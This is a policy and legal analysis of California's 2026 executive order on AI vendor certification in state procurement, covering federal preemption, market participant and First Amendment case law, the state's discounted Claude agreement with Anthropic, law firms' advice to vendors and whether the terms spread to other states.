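In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to remove state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding certain federal funds from states that have them. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". Cleary Gottlieb warns that officials could read that phrase to include some safeguards against discrimination.

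The President cannot preempt a state law by executive order. The task force would need an act of Congress or a constitutional argument to win a case against California. The threat to funding is more immediate, because a state that fears losing a grant may drop a requirement that a court would have upheld.

State purchasing has so far been an exception. In the same order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law preempting state AI rules, but told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on government procurement and use of AI. The White House kept a similar exception in the framework it sent Congress in March 2026, which would let states govern their own use of AI, including what they buy.

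That exception may not protect the whole certification. California is clearly governing its own use of a benefits tool when it asks how the tool treats the state's applicants. But if it asks what a company lets private customers do with the same model, a court might see an attempt to regulate the company through a contract. How much of the certification is protected will therefore depend heavily on the wording of any exception in a federal law.

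Congress does not appear to have enacted the March proposal by December 2026. State AI laws were still in use. Crowell noted that New York's Attorney General announced a new unit in November to enforce that state's AI safety law. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote does not show how senators would treat a narrower bill, so vendors have reason to keep watching for one.

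### When a state acts as a buyer

If Congress preempted state AI laws, California's best defence would be the market participant doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts generally presume that a federal law barring states from regulating does not bar them from making ordinary choices as buyers.

The leading case is *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbour and required every contractor to accept a labour agreement that its project manager had negotiated with the unions. Non-union builders argued that federal labour law overrode the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. On this single project, the agency was acting like a private developer, who could have demanded the same agreement to avoid strikes and finish on time.

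Seven years earlier, in *Wisconsin v. Gould*, the Court had struck down Wisconsin's ban on buying from companies that had violated federal labour law three times in five years. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court found that its real aim was to punish lawbreakers. The ban was in effect a regulation, because it applied whatever the state was buying and had nothing to do with how well a company would perform a contract.

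California itself lost a similar case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), over a law that barred certain employers from using state money to support or oppose unions. The Court held that attaching a regulation to state funds doesn't make it a purchasing decision.

The federal appeals court for California now asks whether the state is trying to buy something efficiently, as a private business would, and whether the purchasing condition is too narrow to suggest a wider policy aim. The state needs a yes to only one of these questions.

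On the first question, California could point out that private companies often ask software suppliers about their safeguards. A buyer can reasonably ask whether a ranking tool works equally well for Spanish speakers before paying for it. Opponents would quote Newsom's recital that procurement can "shape market behavior", which sounds like a regulator's aim. Officials' boasts about the order's national influence would not help the state in court either.

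A certification required for every technology contract would look much more like general policy than one required only for tools that rank benefit applications.

These arguments matter only if a federal law could preempt the certification. *Gould* and *Boston Harbor* both concerned labour relations, where Congress had left states very little room to regulate. No comparable federal statute covers AI vendors' safeguards, so a preemption case against an ordinary certification would probably fail in 2026 even if a court thought California was regulating.

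#### Applying the cases to paragraphs 2 and 3

Paragraph 3 looks more like *Gould* than the certification does, because it would exclude companies for past violations. Its best defence is that federal civil rights and privacy laws often allow states to add their own rules, while federal labour law mostly does not. California would also be safer if it excluded a company only when the court judgment was relevant to the contract. For example, a ruling that a company secretly tracked its users is much more relevant to buying its location software than to buying its printers.

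The closest precedent for a challenge to paragraph 2 is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, and the Supreme Court struck down the law because it interfered with sanctions that Congress had left to the President. A state's choice of suppliers can therefore conflict with national policy. But the risk is low for purchases with state money, because paragraph 2 only helps departments keep buying products that the federal designation statutes do not forbid them to buy, and it doesn't penalise anyone for foreign business.

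### First Amendment limits on contract conditions

The market participant doctrine doesn't protect a state that violates free speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended a rubbish collector's contract after he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must weigh their speech against the government's legitimate interests as a customer.

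Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about how that principle applied to Anthropic. Lin also found that Anthropic would win under the balancing test. Until a higher court resolves the disagreement, California should assume it can reject a product because of its limitations but can't punish a company for its public statements. For example, a department that needs an AI tool for lawful police surveillance may choose a vendor that allows that use. It should not exclude a rival from unrelated contracts because the rival's chief executive criticised the Governor.

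There is also a limit on what the state can require a vendor to say in the certification. Congress had required groups that received money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Supreme Court struck down that condition in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). The government can decide what its money pays for, but it can't use that money to make a recipient profess its beliefs outside the funded programme.

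By that reasoning, California can ask a vendor how often its poster generator refuses forbidden requests. The state would have a much weaker case for asking the vendor to declare that the state's definition of harmful bias is correct, or to adopt that definition for all its customers.

Even asking vendors for an explanation can create legal problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked parts of a state law that required large social networks to report how they defined subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this would probably force companies to express opinions on controversial questions. Courts might give a purchasing condition more leeway, because a vendor can decline to bid, while X had to comply with the law. But "explain what you consider harmful bias" is similar enough to the questions in that case that DGS and CDT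 have reason to avoid it. They could instead ask which outcomes the company measured and what it found.

### Safer designs for a certification

Under the safest certification, the state would ask vendors for facts about the product it is buying and leave them free to make different products for other customers.

| Riskier requirement | Safer version | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that all your models are free of harmful bias | Describe how you tested this product for bias, and the results | Avoids a dispute over the meaning of bias and leaves federal versions alone |
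| Ensure equal results for every racial group | Report the differences you found, their likely causes and what you did about them | Doesn't push vendors to set thresholds by race |
| Prohibit all customers from using your models for surveillance | Describe your safeguards against unlawful surveillance in the service you offer the state | Lets the vendor accept lawful federal uses |
| Adopt the state's views on acceptable speech | Explain how the filter works and how staff can adjust it for lawful content | Asks for facts instead of beliefs |
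| Exclude any company with a past violation | Consider court judgments that bear on the contract | Looks like a buyer's decision, which *Gould* did not |

DGS could strengthen the state's position by writing down a purchasing reason for each question. For a benefits tool, it might record that wrong rankings delay payments and take staff time to correct. A reason written before a lawsuit would be better evidence than one a lawyer thinks of afterwards.

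With these narrower questions, the state would learn less about how a company's other customers use its models. But California doesn't have to limit every subject in the same way. CSAM is illegal under both state and federal law, and Trump's instruction on preemption also exempted child safety. DGS and CDT could therefore ask about safeguards against CSAM across all of a company's products with fairly little legal risk, while limiting questions about bias and civil liberties to the product on offer.

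## How AI companies responded

As of December 2026, there was no certification for AI companies to sign or refuse. They could comment on the order, prepare for it, or keep selling to the state. The clearest example of a sale is an agreement that lets California's public bodies buy Anthropic's Claude at half price. Newsom announced it on 29 June, a month before the recommendations were due.

### What companies and trade groups said

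Newsom probably had Anthropic in mind when he wrote paragraph 2, but the company's statement for the June announcement does not show whether it supports the certifications. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026), Kate Jensen, Anthropic's Head of Americas, said the company felt "a real responsibility to our home state" and had built AI responsibly from the start. She was talking about the sale and did not mention certifications.

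Three trade groups that represent large technology companies, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, do not appear to have issued a prominent statement on the order. They may have been waiting for a draft, because paragraph 1 of the order gave them no specific wording to object to, as lobbyists can do at hearings on a bill.

Press coverage gives little evidence of how the other large vendors responded. StateScoop's *California tightens AI vendor oversight through executive order* (2026), which reports the signing, quotes Newsom but no company or trade group. It does not establish what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI think of the order, or what civil rights and labour groups think. Vendors could have written privately to DGS or CDT, and they have little reason to criticise a large customer publicly before seeing the terms, so their silence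 does not mean they have agreed to sign.

### The Claude agreement

California's agreement with Anthropic is one of the California Department of Technology's (CDT) SITeS contracts, which are pre-negotiated for low-risk office tools. CDT's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) confirms that cities and counties get the same price as state departments. The announcements omit several details a buyer would want.

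| Subject | What the state announced | What to check in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% off each seat, meaning one user's licence | The full price in dollars, and whether the discount covers use that Anthropic bills by volume |
| Who can buy | State departments, cities and counties | For a city, whether its own rules let it buy from a state contract |
| Support | Free staff training, technical help and advice from Anthropic's developers | How much of each, and for how long |
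| Length | Nothing | The end date, and the price after it |
| Certification on AI safeguards | Nothing | Whether the state can add one during the contract |

In August the California Governor's Office (2026) called Claude the first AI productivity tool "available to all state employees". Departments can buy it for their employees, but not every employee has it.

Some departments were using Claude before the agreement. CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use it to find and patch weaknesses in state software. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses it to improve customer service, and the Department of Health Care Services uses it for internal work on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. CDT's director, Chris Given, expects many departments to move their existing use to the new contract and told Politico that this is "very much our intent,"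 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude*. Orders under the contract will therefore include use that the discount did not produce.

Customer service and Medicaid work could easily involve personal data, so a department might still have to consult CDT before buying Claude at the discount for either use.

#### Safeguards and certification

Officials stressed that Claude would assist state employees, not replace them. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* (2026) reported that the state would evaluate each deployment case by case under its AI policies, and that agencies would remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy. In the release, Newsom made a more general promise to use the technology "responsibly, transparently, and in service of people".

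All of these are duties for the state. The announcements contain no commitment by Anthropic on illegal images, biased output or civil rights, and they don't mention any certification like the one in paragraph 1. The California Department of Technology's instructions for SITeS purchases, issued as a procedure for all departments, call for a risk assessment from the buyer but no safeguards statement from the vendor. The references at the end list Newsom's 2023 and 2025 orders but not N-5-26.

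Anthropic still has obligations to the state. CDT tells departments that SITeS purchases must comply with the State Contracting Manual, so the standard GenAI terms presumably apply, including the vendor's duty to provide GenAI that doesn't discriminate. Anthropic presumably also signed the existing civil rights certification. The signed contract would show whether both are true, and could contain a promise that nobody publicised.

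#### Whether the order led to the agreement

The dates make it very unlikely that California's Claude deal came out of the certification and procurement standards in the March order, though The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) described it as the first major commercial agreement "to emerge from that framework".

The California Department of Technology (CDT) was planning to contract directly with GenAI vendors in July 2025. Its *Tech Alert* that month listed such contracts, from which departments could buy "with just a purchase order", among its efforts to speed up adoption. CDT invited proposals on 12 December 2025, according to BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025), a bid tracker's copy of the notice. Proposals were first due on 20 January, but CDT extended the timetable several times. The final deadline was 31 March, one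 day after Newsom signed the order, so bidders must have written most of their proposals before they could read it.

The California Department of Technology's stated aims for the contracts were also different. It wanted pre-negotiated discounts and offers with "the best overall security and costs to the State", according to BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025). When the department launched the contracts in June, it cited the 2025 efficiency order as the reason.

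Newsom's office added to the confusion by saying in the June release that the March order had "strengthened civil rights and privacy" in the state's AI procurement. At that point, DGS and CDT still had a month to submit their advice.

Paragraph 2 also seems to have played no part. The Next Web reported that Given told Politico the federal designation of Anthropic "just didn't come up" in the negotiations. That fits the absence of any public review under paragraph 2 and suggests that CDT's buyers did not think they needed special guidance to deal with the company.

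California could have waited for the recommendations before signing the contract. Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign, and the state used that power to get a lower price, training and technical help. To add a certification requirement now, CDT would need a contract clause that allows it, an amendment that Anthropic accepts, or a renewal. But if the state had waited, departments already using Claude could have kept paying more, and as of December they would still have been waiting. Going ahead was reasonable for low-risk office work, though it meant the state did not treat certification as a precondition for its most publicised AI purchase of the year.

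### Other suppliers

Anthropic is the only SITeS vendor that the state named in its announcements, though there may be others. On 3 November the California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange*, an online catalogue, included six suppliers of general productivity tools with one offering each. Its front page does not name them, and the catalogue covers "various CDT statewide contracts", so the six may not all hold SITeS contracts.

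Some of the six may hold an older type of contract. In its July 2025 notice, CDT named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle as holders of cloud contracts through which departments could get AI tools. A department therefore may not need a SITeS contract to buy a Google or Microsoft product.

The catalogue labels its productivity tools "approved", but CDT warns on the same page that a listing "does not constitute approval to procure, implement, or use that offering". Vendors should not advertise a listing as a state endorsement, and departments still have to do their own risk assessments of listed tools.

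CDT posts each SITeS vendor's contract and instructions on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website, where buyers can compare them. Buyers should compare prices after the discount, because a product with a larger discount can still cost more. With invented prices, for example, 200 seats of an assistant at $60 a month each with a 50% discount would cost $12,000 a year more than 200 seats of a rival at $25 with no discount. Buyers should also compare the end dates and check whether each product lets an administrator restrict web searches to state government sites, which the short risk form requires.

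### What law firms advised

Law firms published most of their advice to vendors about the order in April 2026, before any recommendations could have been available. The firms also sell the help they recommend. Morgan Lewis, Ropes & Gray, Akin and Wiley all ended their alerts by inviting readers to get in touch, and companies are more likely to do so if they think a new requirement is imminent. The advice may still be sound, but this incentive is a reason to discount the more confident forecasts, such as Morgan Lewis's prediction that AI certifications would become "a standard feature of state procurements".

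The most useful advice is to make an inventory of AI tools, which Cleary Gottlieb put first on its list. Vendors already have to disclose GenAI in their bids, so they need a complete record of the tools they use. Baker Botts (2026) suggested updating both internal AI policies and those with outside suppliers. The supplier policies matter most to a company that builds on someone else's model, because it may need the developer's help to answer a question about training data.

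The firms also recommended reviewing safeguards against bias. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) advises companies to compare their measures with the subjects the order covers, then with their existing legal duties. Vendors of higher-risk tools can use the same records now, since the state's special GenAI terms already require them to measure bias. Akin added that an answer may need input from product, engineering and compliance teams. A small company where one person covers all three areas would do well to start with the product the state is most likely to buy.

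Cleary Gottlieb also told companies to watch for a possible conflict with federal rules on bias, which Morgan Lewis compared to a problem contractors have faced since early 2025, when they began having to reconcile a federal ban on some diversity practices with state contracts that require them. That experience should help contractors keep track of two sets of promises. The AI problem is probably easier, because a software vendor can often sell each government a differently configured product, whereas a company's single workforce has to satisfy both governments at once.

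Some of the advice went further than the order. Cleary Gottlieb thought contractors would probably have to watermark AI-generated content, but paragraph 1 doesn't mention watermarks, and the guidance in paragraph 5 is for state departments. The special terms that DGS and CDT adopted in 2025 for higher-risk tools do require some vendors to mark their output.

Baker Botts also encouraged companies to take part in the AI Community of Practice, one of the state groups through which Newsom wanted agencies to share good practice. The firm said companies could then help shape the standards "rather than being told, after the fact, of their obligations". Taking part could be an easy way to hear about a draft early if the group admits vendors, which a company would need to check first.

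Most of these steps make sense even if California never introduces the certification. The rules already in force can justify a vendor's inventory, dated test results and letter from its model's developer. A vendor has much less reason to pay for a complete certification programme before a certification form exists. It is not known how many companies followed the advice, because inventories made under legal privilege are meant to stay private.

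### Whether California's terms became a national baseline

Ropes & Gray predicted that the order's requirements would become a "de facto baseline" for responsible AI across the country, as had happened with privacy law. The firm argued that large companies might put the requirements into their own contracts and that small ones might adopt them as a credential. NationGraph's *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* similarly claimed that losing access to state contracts would have commercial effects beyond Sacramento, but it based this claim on the mistaken assumption that the standards already existed.

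The comparison with privacy law is weaker than it seems. California's main privacy law gives consumers rights over their data, which the businesses it covers must honour whether or not they sell to the state. Many found it simpler to build one system for the whole country than a separate one for Californians. A certification that requires a company to explain its safeguards creates no similar pressure to change its product, because the company can fill in California's form and keep selling the product unchanged, in California and elsewhere.

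Casey, the legal technology adviser, made nearly the opposite forecast in Bloomberg Government, where she predicted that other governments would copy the method and that there might soon be "50 states with 50 procurement standards pulling in different directions". Vendors would then have more forms but no common baseline. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because other states could cover the same three subjects but ask different questions about them. In that case, a vendor would probably keep one master answer and adapt it for each state.

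Neither forecast could have come true in full by December 2026, because no text of the certification was public. Other states had no terms to copy, and companies had none to adopt. Any influence so far would have to come from the order itself. For instance, a governor might have signed a similar order, or a company might have rewritten a policy because it expected to have to certify that policy.

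#### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that a company changed a practice because of the order would be its own explanation, such as a policy update or securities filing that cites the order. Timing alone would be weak evidence. If an image-sharing platform improved its removal of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) in May 2026, it was more likely responding to the federal 48-hour removal duty, which became enforceable that month. A developer that added hidden labels to images in August probably did so because of California's AI Transparency Act. Ropes & Gray expected the order and Colorado's AI law to set best practice together, so a new bias policy could be a response to either or neither.

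A comparison group would help isolate the effect of selling to California. Suppose a researcher follows 20 companies that sell AI to the state and 20 similar ones that don't. At the start, four in each group publish tests for harmful bias. Two years later, 12 of the sellers and ten of the others do. The number rose by eight among the sellers and by six among the others, which had no state contracts to protect. The apparent effect of selling to California is therefore two companies, and with groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. This method would still miss some of the influence, because a company outside the state's market might copy a competitor inside it.

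The wording of another state's order could show whether it drew on Newsom's. If it required vendors to "attest to and explain" their safeguards and listed "human autonomy" next to voting and free speech, it almost certainly did. A shared focus on AI and discrimination would be weaker evidence, because many governments worry about that. Newsom's office says other states have modelled laws on SB 53, the frontier AI law, and readers can check this by comparing the texts.

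Vendors can sell to many states on similar terms without any of those states adopting another's safeguards, so a similar purchase by another state would not be evidence of California's influence. StateScoop noted that Maryland announced its own deal with Anthropic in 2025, before California's order. California and Texas were the first two states to join a $15 million Anthropic programme that gives public agencies Claude credits and help with cybersecurity.
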